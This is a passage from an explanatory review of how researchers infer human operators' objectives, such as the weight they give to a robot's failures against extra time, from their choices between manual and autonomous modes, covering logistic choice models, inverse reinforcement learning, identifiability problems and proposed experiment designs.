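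Suppose that manual mode takes 20 seconds longer than autonomous mode and never fails, and that effort and switching don't matter. Operators choose manual 73% of the time when autonomous mode fails 10% of the time, and 95% of the time when it fails 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). Taken one at a time, the choices at the 10% failure rate contradict each other, since some put the failure price above 200 seconds and others put it below. The logistic model treats the minority choices as noise whose frequency depends on how close the costs are. The log-odds are about 1 and 3, which gives two equations:

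0.1 × failure weight − 20 × time weight = 1

0.2 × failure weight − 20 × time weight = 3

Subtracting the first from the second gives a failure weight of 20, which makes the time weight 0.05 per second. The ratio of the two is 20 / 0.05 = 400, so these operators count one failure as equivalent to 400 seconds of extra time. They would be indifferent between the modes if the machine failed 5% of the time.

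The size of the weights describes how consistently operators act on what they value, which is given by the ratio of the weights. If both weights were twice as large, a failure would still count as much as 400 seconds, but operators would choose manual 88% and 99.8% of the time.

The weights on other terms can be estimated the same way. If operators treat each switch of mode as equivalent to losing 10 seconds, D is 0.5 higher for someone already in manual mode and 0.5 lower for someone in autonomous mode. At the 10% failure rate, the operator in manual mode would choose manual 82% of the time, and the one in autonomous mode would choose it 62% of the time. An observer can estimate the switching weight from this gap if the log includes the operator's mode before each choice.

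### Fitting the weights

Real data usually cover many conditions, and no set of weights matches every share exactly. The standard solution is maximum likelihood. For any trial weights, the model gives a probability for each choice in the log. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole log, and a computer adjusts the weights to maximise this likelihood.

Suppose the invented shares come from 100 choices at each failure rate. If the operator considers a failure as bad as 200 extra seconds, the model predicts an even split at the 10% rate. The recorded choices are then about 59,000 times less probable, even with the best time weight, than if a failure is as bad as 400 extra seconds, so the data clearly rule out 200 seconds.

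But the results set no upper limit on the delay operators would accept to avoid a failure. The 95% range starts at about 250 seconds. Operators who gave time no weight, and so would accept any delay, might choose manual about 76% and 91% of the time at the two rates. A sample of 100 choices at each rate is too small to reliably distinguish those shares from 73% and 95%.

Economists have the same problem when they estimate what people would pay for something by dividing one weight by another. Carson (2019) argues that the correct standard error of such a ratio is undefined, because the weight in the denominator could be arbitrarily close to zero. Other specialists in choice models dispute this, but anyone estimating the ratio of the failure weight to the time weight should at least check how precisely the data determine the time weight. The best remedy is to vary the delay as well as the failure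 rate. If manual mode always takes 20 seconds longer, a fixed liking for automation would affect choices in the same way as a dislike of delay, which is one of several ways different objectives can fit the same data.

### Drivers who take over from cruise control

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017), in *Resuming manual control or not?*, fitted a model of this type to real mode changes. Twenty-three BMW employees drove a car with adaptive cruise control along 35.5 km of motorway near Munich at peak times. In each second that the system was on, drivers could leave it on, switch it off, or override it by pressing the accelerator. The analysis covered 23,568 seconds in which the system was on and the radar detected a car in front. Drivers switched the system off 55 times and overrode it 106 times.

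Likelihood is a better measure of these models than accuracy, because a model that always predicted no change would have been right 99.3% of the time while missing every change. The log-likelihood rose from −1,067 for a model that used only the overall frequency of each action to −818 for the full model. Varotto and colleagues calculated this fit on the same drives they had used to estimate the weights, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict new ones.

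The odds of switching off nearly tripled when the driver was closing on the car in front 10 km/h faster. They rose almost sevenfold within 1,600 metres of an exit, and almost sixfold for each car that would cut in during the next three seconds. That last estimate assumes that drivers foresaw these cars perfectly. Some drivers took over more readily than others in the same traffic. A driver one standard deviation above average in this readiness had more than twice the average driver's odds.

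The ratio of the two weights implies that approaching an exit affected drivers' decisions to take over as much as closing on the car in front about 18 km/h faster. This ratio compares two features of the traffic, so it isn't a failure price, which would compare two consequences of a choice. Drivers approaching an exit may have wanted to avoid missing it, or may have expected the cruise control to handle the slip road badly. The model therefore describes when drivers take over but doesn't recover their objective. A follow-up, *Modelling decisions of control transitions*, adds the psychological explanation that drivers intervene when their feeling of risk leaves the range they find acceptable. This is closer to a decision rule than to a trade-off between consequences.

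### When one choice changes the next

The logistic model in its basic form treats each choice as isolated, but the mode an operator chooses now can change the cost of the next subtask. Suppose an operator with a failure price of 400 seconds faces two subtasks in a row, starting in autonomous mode. Each takes 20 seconds longer by hand, the machine fails at each 10% of the time, and each switch of mode is equivalent to losing 20 seconds. A failure doesn't stop the job. If the operator considers whole plans, and the time weight is 0.05 as before, the probabilities are:

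| Plan | Extra time | Switches | Expected failures | Total cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, autonomous | 0 s | 0 | 0.2 | 80 s | 20% |
| Autonomous, manual | 20 s | 1 | 0.1 | 80 s | 20% |
| Manual, autonomous | 20 s | 2 | 0.1 | 100 s | 7% |
| Manual, manual | 40 s | 1 | 0 | 60 s | 53% |

The operator does the first subtask by hand about 61% of the time. If it were the only subtask, the split would be even, because the 20 seconds of extra work and the 20-second switch balance the risk of failure, which the operator treats as equivalent to 40 seconds. The operator leans towards manual because already being in manual mode avoids a switch if the second subtask is also done by hand. An observer who knew the time and switching weights but ignored the second subtask would infer a failure weight of almost 490 seconds.

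Kirlik allowed for such effects by computing the best policy from assumed costs. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses observed behaviour to infer the costs that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

The best-known version is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). It describes each path, a complete sequence of situations and actions, by a few totals. For a picking job, these could be the seconds taken and the numbers of failures and switches. The cost of a path is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight.

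Many sets of weights make the observed behaviour optimal. Even setting them all to zero does, because every path is then equally good. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, therefore calls the problem ill-posed. To narrow down the weights, Ziebart and colleagues require the model to reproduce the average totals in the data. The operator in the table averages about 27 extra seconds and 0.07 failures per job, so a model of that operator must average the same.

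Many different mixtures of paths could still produce those averages. The method picks the mixture with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, so that it doesn't add preferences the data give no reason for. The result has a simple form. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) writes it in terms of costs:

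probability of a path = e^(−cost of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. If there are only two paths of one choice each, this is the logistic model again.

The analyst starts with a guess at the weights and computes the average totals, such as failures and time taken, that the model would produce. If the model's operators fail more often than the real ones, the analyst raises the failure weight. If they take longer, the analyst raises the time weight. The analyst repeats this until all the averages match. The resulting weights are also the maximum likelihood weights.

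Most real problems have too many paths to list. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the end of the job and computes one number for each situation, summarising all the ways of finishing from there. These numbers give the probability of each action. A second pass, from the start of the job, then calculates how often each situation would occur under the model, which gives the average totals.

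Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers, using over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 cabs in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 totals, including miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and fitted one set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. Time alone therefore predicted most of the drivers' routes, and the other weights improved the predictions modestly.

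They also converted the weights for turns and types of road into seconds of lost time. Each new stretch of road, for example, was equivalent to losing 1.4 seconds. Of these examples, this one comes closest to recovering the weight an operator gives to failure, because the estimates are readable trade-offs and helped to predict new trips. However, the estimates describe the drivers as a group, and nobody had an independent measure of how much a driver disliked turning left.

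### Paths that depend on luck

A taxi driver who turns left knows where the car will go, but an operator who chooses autonomous mode for a picking robot doesn't know whether it will fail. Ziebart and colleagues make their formula manageable by assuming that this kind of randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the formula in terms of cost, with the probability of a path proportional to the chance of its outcomes multiplied by e^(−cost).

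This works badly for failures. In the first invented example, autonomous mode has a 90% chance of a path with no extra cost and a 10% chance of a path with a failure cost of 20. The formula gives the second path almost no probability, as if the operator could choose which path occurs. It predicts that operators will choose manual 29% of the time, although the expected costs imply 73%. Even with an infinite failure cost and no weight on time, it could not predict more than 53%.

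*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points to Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, as a remedy for the original method's main theoretical drawback. In the later method, each choice depends only on what the operator could know at the time, so the risk of failure enters as an expected cost, as in the table of plans. It is therefore the version to use for estimating an operator's weight on failure from sequences of mode choices.

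Researchers have also applied the maximum-entropy method to people who step in to correct a machine, as in *MEReQ* (2024). *MEReQ* notes that the learned behaviour performs as well as the person's if their average totals match, whatever weights the person really has. This result is more useful for making a robot do the job well than for finding out why the person stepped in.

### Choosing which robot to control

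*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a working example of an operator choosing between modes. One operator supervises several robots that normally run by themselves and can take control of one at a time, so picking a robot means choosing where to use manual mode. People can watch a few robots at once and pick sensibly, but they lose track when there are many. Swamy and colleagues therefore learn from the choices an operator makes with a few robots, and use the result to choose among many.

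They assume that the operator gives each robot a score for how useful it would be to take it over, and that the score depends only on that robot's own situation. The operator then chooses according to the Luce choice model, which extends the logistic model to any number of options:

probability of choosing robot i = e^(score of robot i) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

For example, if four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator chooses the first 61% of the time, the second 22% and each of the others 8%. The operator can make mistakes, but picks higher-scoring robots more often.

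The procedure has four phases. In the first, the operator controls a single robot, which learns to imitate the operator's actions. In the second, the operator manages a small group of robots while a computer logs each choice and fits the scores by maximum likelihood. A small neural network replaces the weighted sum, so the scores can depend on a robot's situation in complicated ways. In the third, the operator manages a larger group, and the software switches the operator to the robot with the highest score. In the fourth, the robots learn from the operator's new actions.

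Swamy and colleagues first tried this with a simulated operator in a video game, where robots crossed three rooms, avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. The researchers knew the simulated operator's true score for each robot, which was the improvement in expected reward from taking it over, so they could check the method's estimates. After the method had learned from choices among four robots, the robot it scored highest out of 12 was also the one with the highest true score 79% of the time.

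A simpler method reached only 32%. It learned to classify each robot's situation separately, by whether the operator had taken over. But an operator may ignore a robot in trouble because another is in worse trouble, and the simpler method then wrongly treats the first as not needing help. The same mistake can occur with a single robot if the log leaves out other jobs competing for the operator's attention.

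Twelve people then played the game, learning with four robots and managing 12. The team earned significantly more reward when the software chose the robot than when the person did. People also rated this assisted version easier, at 4.50 out of 7 against 2.92. They felt more successful with it too, but after seeing their results they rated their success almost the same in both versions (3.25 and 2.92). The robots that learned from the assisted sessions did slightly better afterwards, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

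The learned scores differed in sensible ways between people. One person's model predicted takeovers near the goal, where that person's robots couldn't finish the task alone, and another's predicted them near health packs, where the robots tended to get stuck. In a small demonstration with real robots, one of the researchers trained the system on two robots and then used it with three. The team again did better with assistance.

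The human study compared the learned scores only with people's own choices. It did not test software that switched people between robots by a simpler rule, such as picking the robot that had made the least progress. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from relieving people of the choice rather than from learning their preferences.

Swamy and colleagues recovered something more general than a list of past choices, because the scores worked with three times as many robots. But each score combines what the operator wants with how badly the robot is likely to do without help, so it isn't a fixed set of values. If an update taught the robots to finish near the goal, a person who had been taking over there would have no reason to continue, and the old scores would be wrong even though the person's objective hadn't changed. The method never estimates the underlying reward. Swamy and colleagues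 assume that people's scores serve that reward as well as possible, but note that the method is still useful when the scores fall short, because it then reproduces the person's imperfect choices.

### Learning a weight from steering

Other researchers start with an objective and leave only one number for the operator's behaviour to settle. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, gave a mobile robot some rules it must always obey and others that it should follow if the price is reasonable. Leaving aside a constant that weights the repeated part of the route, the robot plans its route to minimise:

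cost = travel cost + β × violations of the optional rules

β plays the same role as the failure price. It is the extra travel the operator would accept to avoid one violation. The robot starts with a guess for β. The operator can steer the robot off its planned route at any time, and the software then looks for a β that would have made the operator's route the best one.

In a simulated office, a robot had to make deliveries and, if possible, avoid one corridor. With β initially at 30, it took a long detour to avoid the corridor. After the operator drove it through the corridor, the estimate fell to about 16, and the robot began to use the corridor on its own. In another simulation, β started at zero. The operator's steering raised it to 11.3, and the robot then gave more priority to an optional collection task.

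Guo and colleagues also tested the method with a known β of 15, and the estimate was 13.4 on a small problem and 16.5 on a larger one. They note that the learned value may differ from the true one even when both lead to the same route. For instance, if the detour adds 20 units of travel, the robot takes the corridor for any β below 20. The method therefore recovers the weight only approximately, and only because the designers had already decided what else was in the objective. An operator who drove through the corridor just to see whether it was clear would also lower the estimated β.

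### Learning who should do what

Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017), in *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, studied a choice closer to an autonomy plan, which partner does which step and when. A person and a Baxter, the robot model Robinson used, assembled a toolbox together. The robot fetched parts and held them while the person screwed them together. They could do this in many equally good ways, but one person might want the parts one at a time to keep the bench clear.

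The robot starts with a value for every possible decision, computed from the task alone. It then learns a second value that represents the person's preference and adds the two:

full value = task value + preference value

When the robot makes or proposes a decision the person doesn't want, the person gives the right one. The software then adjusts the preference value so that the corrected decision scores higher in similar situations. To avoid mistakes, the robot can ask before it acts. In the experiment with the real robot, it asked only when it was unsure. It estimated its uncertainty by comparing the predictions of 25 versions of the model, each trained on a different random part of the data.

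The person corrected the robot 19 times during the first assembly and five times during the fourth, although the fourth began with one of the parts already on the bench. In simulations of a block-stacking task, the robot still learned the preference when the person left 40% of its wrong decisions uncorrected.

This is good evidence that the robot learned something that carried over to a slightly different start, though the real experiment involved only one user. But Munzer and colleagues' robot learned a bonus or penalty for particular decisions, which fits the choices without identifying the reason behind them. The simulated block-stackers disliked picking up blue blocks, and the preference value would be much the same whether the blocks were heavy or the stackers disliked the colour.

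### Predicting when people will step in

A model can predict choices well without estimating an objective. Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, trained a neural network on about 694,000 choices between gambles by 926 people. It predicted a person's next choice with about 83% accuracy. They used the predictions to decide what an automated adviser should suggest, and tested the adviser on simulated operators. The network has no separate weight for risk, so it can't be used to estimate how much a person would give up to avoid a loss.

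More recent work has applied prediction to AI agents that use websites for people. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as they supervised an agent on 400 web tasks and took over when they wanted. The participants showed four styles of intervention. Some hardly ever intervened, some intervened often, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. Participants said they stepped in to correct mistakes, enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned, or handle pages the agent couldn't manage.

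The team then trained language models to predict, before each action of the agent, whether the person would intervene. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%, but these figures are percentage points above untrained models that were usually wrong. The better of the trained models was right 85.3% of the time, the same as always predicting that the person wouldn't intervene. On a measure that also rewards good timing, it scored 0.303 out of 1, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.293 without any training on these data.

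Sixteen people later used an agent that asked for help only when the model predicted they would intervene, and rated it 36.8% higher than people had rated the earlier version. Twelve of them had never used the earlier version and four had used it in a previous round, so differences between groups or occasions may explain part of the gain. The system predicts interventions with limited success and does not infer an objective. People gave their reasons in questionnaires; the model did not infer them.

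Related systems learn when a person wants an agent to act alone and when to ask. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* describes one that learns from human feedback which level of autonomy suits each situation, and proves that under certain conditions it will settle on the right level. It learned quickly in simulations of a delivery robot and a self-driving car. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses the decisions of people with similar preferences to predict whether someone would let an agent use a piece of personal data. *PrefIx* (2026) sorts users into types, such as those who want to confirm every action and those who want to confirm none. All of these could reduce unnecessary questions without learning what the user is trading off.

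*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines whether a shopping agent can learn which purchases each customer would let it make without asking, using examples the customer has labelled. An agent may know exactly which shoes a customer wants and still not know whether it may buy them, because permission also depends on whether the customer can return them, how the price compares with what they usually pay, and how good the evidence about the product is. The learned limit between purchases the agent may make and those it must check predicts permission. Recovering the customer's objective would also require knowing how much they would pay to avoid being asked or to avoid an unwanted purchase.

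### A model of the decision to take over

The recent model that comes nearest to the objective of an operator choosing a mode is from Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*. It is meant for training robots, and treats a person's decision not to intervene as evidence that the robot is doing well enough. The probability of taking over depends on three quantities:

probability of taking over = Φ(value of the person's own action − value the person expects from the robot's action − c)

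Φ is an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic curve, and c represents the effort of intervening. If the person's own action is better than the robot's by c, the probability that they intervene is 50%. With a higher c, the person tolerates worse behaviour from the robot before stepping in.

A log of choices mixes together a person's beliefs about the robot and the effort of intervening, but this model separates them. The software learns a "mental model" of what the person believes the robot will do, and uses it to calculate the expected value of the robot's action. The effort of intervening has its own term, much like an engagement cost. In a study with 10 people who supervised a robot arm putting a block through a hole, the model predicted interventions better than either an ordinary neural network or the assumption that nobody would intervene.

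But Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task instead of estimating it from people's behaviour. In their simulations, they chose it to keep interventions below 30% of the time. The software learns how a person would do the task and what the person expects of the robot, but not how much effort the person would spend to prevent a mistake, which is the weight that matters most here.

The model is also based only on the current moment, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers before they take over. *Q-OIL* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the robot had typically been making less progress than usual just before they took over. If people do wait, an observer who ignores this may conclude from their tolerance of poor performance that they dislike intervening.

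In the same study, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Taking over may still have been the right decision, since a person can rescue a stalled robot with a few clumsy movements. But most of these methods assume that people's choices are close to optimal and that large mistakes are rare. If people often make things worse, a method that treats each correction as evidence of what they want will learn some of their mistakes as preferences.

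## Why do the same choices fit many objectives, and which experiments separate them?

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the analyst's assumptions determine a single value for it. The weights in an operator's objective often aren't identifiable, and logging more choices of the same kind doesn't help. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, two objectives that produce identical behaviour also produce identical data, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

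Even a perfect fit doesn't show what the operator is optimising. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists estimate objectives from sequences of choices (dynamic discrete choice) alongside the machine learning methods. They point out that an analyst can always take the logarithm of the probability of each choice and call it the person's reward. For an operator who works by hand 73% of the time, this gives manual mode a reward of −0.31 and autonomous mode a reward of −1.31. These rewards reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, but because they only restate them, they can't predict what the operator would do with a faster robot.

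### Scale and noise

As in the logistic example, the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently an operator chooses, so only their ratio is informative about the operator's priorities. We can't tell from choices whether an operator cares more about everything or chooses more carefully, but confusing the two doesn't affect the estimated weight on failure relative to the other weights.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of robustness is rare. They study the effects of misspecifying the standard noisy-choice model, which extends the logistic model to sequences of actions. A wrong noise level is the only error guaranteed to leave the inferred reward ranking all possible policies correctly, because it only rescales that reward.

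However, the noise has to be the same throughout. Suppose an operator with the same options and the same objective chooses manual 95% of the time when rested and 82% when tired, so the log-odds of choosing manual fall from about 3 to 1.5. If the operator was tired whenever the scene was cluttered, an analyst who assumed constant noise would wrongly conclude that clutter halves the advantage of manual mode.

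### Beliefs and values

An operator who expects the machine to fail 20% of the time and considers a failure as bad as losing 200 seconds will treat autonomous mode as if it took 40 seconds longer. So will an operator who expects it to fail 10% of the time and considers a failure as bad as losing 400 seconds. If manual mode never fails, the two will make the same choices however long each mode takes. They will still agree when the machine gets better or worse, as long as the first operator always expects twice as many failures as the second.

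Choices generally provide too little information to identify the objective behind them. For example, Kirlik's helicopter model has four states and two actions, so a complete record of a pilot's behaviour consists of four probabilities. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 37 unknown numbers for the pilot's rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and discounting of later rewards. Analysts usually address this shortage by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations.

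Conversely, if the analyst knows the reward, choices can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could use players' serve directions to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

Mistaken beliefs can help an analyst who knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the hole. Likewise, an operator who underestimates the machine's failure rate may use it where a better-informed operator never would, which gives the analyst an upper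 bound on the penalty the operator assigns to a failure.

### Costs that cancel out over a job

Some changes to an objective alter the reward at almost every step without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the main example, potential-based shaping. Give every situation an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential, and set:

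new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The discount factor γ is 1 when later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The potential added when a person enters a situation is subtracted when they leave it, so over a whole job only the potentials at the start and the end remain, and these don't affect which plan is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged in every environment.

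Programmers use shaping to give a learning machine hints without changing what it ought to learn. The same property makes objectives harder to infer, because different ones can lead to the same choices. Suppose that in a long job one operator treats taking over as a loss of 15 seconds and handing back as a loss of 5, while another treats them as losses of 5 and 15. Each switch to manual eventually leads to a switch back, so both lose 20 seconds per round trip and have the same best plan, even though the first is more reluctant to take over and the second is more reluctant to hand back. Kirlik's formula for the designers' strategy has the same property when delays carry no penalty. Taking 8 seconds to engage the autopilot and 1 second to disengage it gives the same average reward as the reverse.

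Skalse and Abate show that noisy choices leave one other ambiguity of this kind. An analyst can move reward between an action's possible results without changing the predicted choices, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. If autonomous mode fails 10% of the time, an operator who dislikes failures and penalises each one by 400 seconds will show the same pattern of choices as an operator who dislikes the machine itself and penalises every use by 40 seconds. If an upgrade halves the failure rate, the first operator's expected penalty falls to 20 seconds and the second's stays at 40, so their choices can now differ.

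An objective that fits one environment may therefore fail in another. Skalse and Abate prove that it can be as wrong as possible even if the two environments' probabilities barely differ. For example, an objective could add 90,000 seconds for each failure and subtract 10,000 seconds for each success. At a failure rate of 10%, these terms cancel on average, so they change no choices. At 11%, they add an expected 1,000 seconds to autonomous mode.

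An objective like that is implausible for a picking robot, and the theorem is about the worst case. When the objective has only two terms, a small error in the failure rate has a limited effect. Suppose an operator is indifferent between the modes when manual takes 40 seconds longer and never fails. One failure is then as bad as 400 seconds of delay if the machine fails 10% of the time, and 333 seconds if it fails 12%. But restricting the objective limits the error only if the restrictions are roughly true. Rawat and Rust make the same point about the common practice of assuming that one action's reward is known in every situation. This assumption determines all the other rewards, but if it is wrong, the model can fit past choices perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

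A better remedy is to observe the same people in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different probabilities can determine the rewards up to a constant. Some predictions don't require a second environment. If only the joystick gets faster, the operator who hates failures and the one who hates the machine will respond identically, so the analyst doesn't need to know which is which.

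### Preferences and the decision rule

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how operators turn their objectives into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which covers all the skill, bias and habit that turn the reward into behaviour. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so the analyst can't rule out any reward from behaviour without assumptions about the planner.

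An operator who always aligns fragile objects by hand may want to avoid breakages and be acting sensibly. She may instead have no objective and be following a fixed habit, or she may want to break things but always choose the mode least likely to do so.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible account, so preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the last one, absurd as it is. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The habit account needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. The account in which she wants breakages only adds a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner in the sensible account, which makes the program almost no longer. A realistic account of a person has to include how strong each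 bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer than the habit account.

Observing the operator in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because an operator who always does the opposite of what she wants can do so in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity can be harmful, since an assistant that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

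Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In a follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong adds that a simple assumption can pick out a complicated reward. For a picking robot, assuming that operators would rather not drop the object is enough to rule out the hypothesis that they want breakages, and few people would dispute that assumption.

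A more practical problem is distinguishing an operator who weighs time against risk from one who follows a fixed limit on risk. An experimenter can do this by making manual mode slower and observing which mode the operator chooses, because only the first kind of operator will abandon manual mode once it becomes slow enough.

Another reply is to learn the decision rule from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this, learning the rule and the reward in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate it found significant practical difficulties. Their own results show that if the analyst only wants to know which policy is best, not how all policies rank, the noisy-choice model tolerates any rule under which people take every action sometimes and the best one most often. The model in which people always choose the best action tolerates no error.

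Analysts can also be wrong about which options the operator considered. If an operator doesn't use one of the robot's settings because they never noticed it, an analyst will think they rejected it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies errors of this kind, which can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### How far ahead the operator looks

Suppose an operator in autonomous mode could take over for one subtask, which would make the subtask 20 seconds longer and reduce the probability of failure by 10 percentage points. Taking over takes 10 seconds, and handing back afterwards takes another 10. An operator who considers both switches counts 40 extra seconds, and is indifferent between the modes if they would spend 400 seconds to avoid a certain failure. An operator who forgets about handing back counts 30, and is indifferent if they would spend 300. The same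 behaviour therefore fits both an operator who counts the second switch and minds failure more, and one who overlooks it and minds failure less.

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan to the end of the task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead let the planning depth vary with the situation. They trained several planners on one shared reward. Each planner adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A separate network learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

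The test used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In episodes not used for training, the model's most likely action matched the person's 64.7% of the time on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. When the mixture of depths was fixed within each episode instead of changing from moment to moment, the model's figures fell to 61.7% and 67.5%.

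However, a model that imitated people's actions, with no reward or planning, did even better, at 68.9% and 79.4%. Predictive accuracy therefore can't be the reason to believe in the inferred reward or depth. On the highway, the amount by which depth shifts near another car also varied a lot between training runs. More encouragingly, the new and standard methods produced similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86, so in these tasks at least, the assumption about foresight made only a moderate difference to the reward.

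Kim and colleagues suggest testing the inferred depth by changing people's foresight directly, for instance with time pressure. With a picking robot, experimenters could easily tell operators whether the job ends after the current subtask. If it does, nobody has to hand back control. The far-sighted operator in the example will accept up to 30 extra seconds of manual work instead of 20, while the short-sighted one will still accept only 20.

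### One objective for several people

Suppose half the people in a group treat one failure as equal to 100 seconds of lost time, the other half treat it as equal to 700, and everyone is perfectly consistent. The experimenter offers three choices between manual and autonomous mode, in which the modes tie if a failure is equal to 200, 400 and 600 seconds respectively. Half the group will choose manual mode every time, and the other half will choose autonomous mode every time. An analyst who pools the choices may well report that people treat a failure as equal to around 400 seconds and choose with a great deal of noise. This describes nobody in the group, because the apparent noise comes entirely from differences between people.

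Real groups can be almost as divided. In the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues, for instance, many participants paid nothing for control, so the average control premium didn't describe them. An analyst can avoid this mistake by collecting enough choices to estimate each person's weights separately, or by fitting a model that lets the weights vary between people. Robinson's participants each made two free choices, which were too few for either method.

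### An experiment that would separate them

In Robinson's experiment, time and failure mostly changed together because the only quick setting was also unreliable. A better experiment would vary each separately, for example by slowing the joystick or making the software pick the wrong object at a chosen rate.

| What the experimenter varies | Possible values | Explanations this separates |
|---|---|---|
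| Extra time needed by hand | 10, 30 or 60 s | Weighing time against risk, or following a fixed limit on risk |
| Machine's failure rate | 5%, 15% or 30% | Disliking failure, or disliking the machine |
| Time to reset after a failure | 0, 60 or 120 s | Saving time, or avoiding failure for other reasons |
| Time to engage the automation | 0 or 10 s | Disliking automation, or disliking the work of setting it up |

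These values give 54 combinations. At about a minute per pick, an operator could try them all in about an hour, though a reliable estimate for each person would require repeats. To save time, operators could make several choices in advance and carry out only one, selected at random.

Varying the reset time would help explain the 240-second bound from Robinson's study. Suppose an operator treats a failure as equivalent to losing 240 seconds when a reset takes 60 seconds, and 300 seconds when it takes 120. This operator counts each second of resetting as a second lost, and the remaining 180 seconds come from something else. That could be the time for another attempt, embarrassment or fear of blame, but these choices wouldn't show which.

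Operators should practise each mode until their performance levels off, because a novice who expects little of the automation can look like someone who dislikes using it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* supports this concern by showing that, under many decision rules, a trial-and-error learner that starts with different estimates of how good each option is behaves exactly like one that receives shaped rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer preferences while a person is still learning. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases, so it is safer to wait until the learning is mostly over.

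Practice can also mislead operators by chance. If the machine fails 10% of the time, about one operator in eight will see no failures in 20 practice picks. The experimenter can prevent this by scheduling exactly two failures at random positions. Practice makes it less likely that operators hold very different beliefs, but they may still draw the wrong conclusions.

**Operators' beliefs.** Before each choice, the experimenter should therefore ask operators how many of the next 100 picks they expect to fail in each mode, and pay them for accurate answers. Using these answers in place of the true failure rates distinguishes an operator who expects 20% of picks to fail and would spend 200 seconds to avoid each failure from one who expects 10% and would spend 400. But asking may change the choices, as it seems to have done in the quiz experiment. To check this, it would be sensible to ask only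 a random half of the operators and compare the two groups' choices. Even if asking has no effect, operators may not act on the beliefs they state.

One experiment varies how much operators are paid for different outcomes. Suppose they start with a bonus and lose 1p for every second they take and £2 for every failure. If a failed pick needs no reset or second attempt, someone who cares only about the money will spend up to 200 extra seconds to avoid a failure. Raising the fine to £3 should raise that limit to 300 seconds. If it rises by much less, the operator is pursuing something other than the payment or hasn't understood how the payment works.

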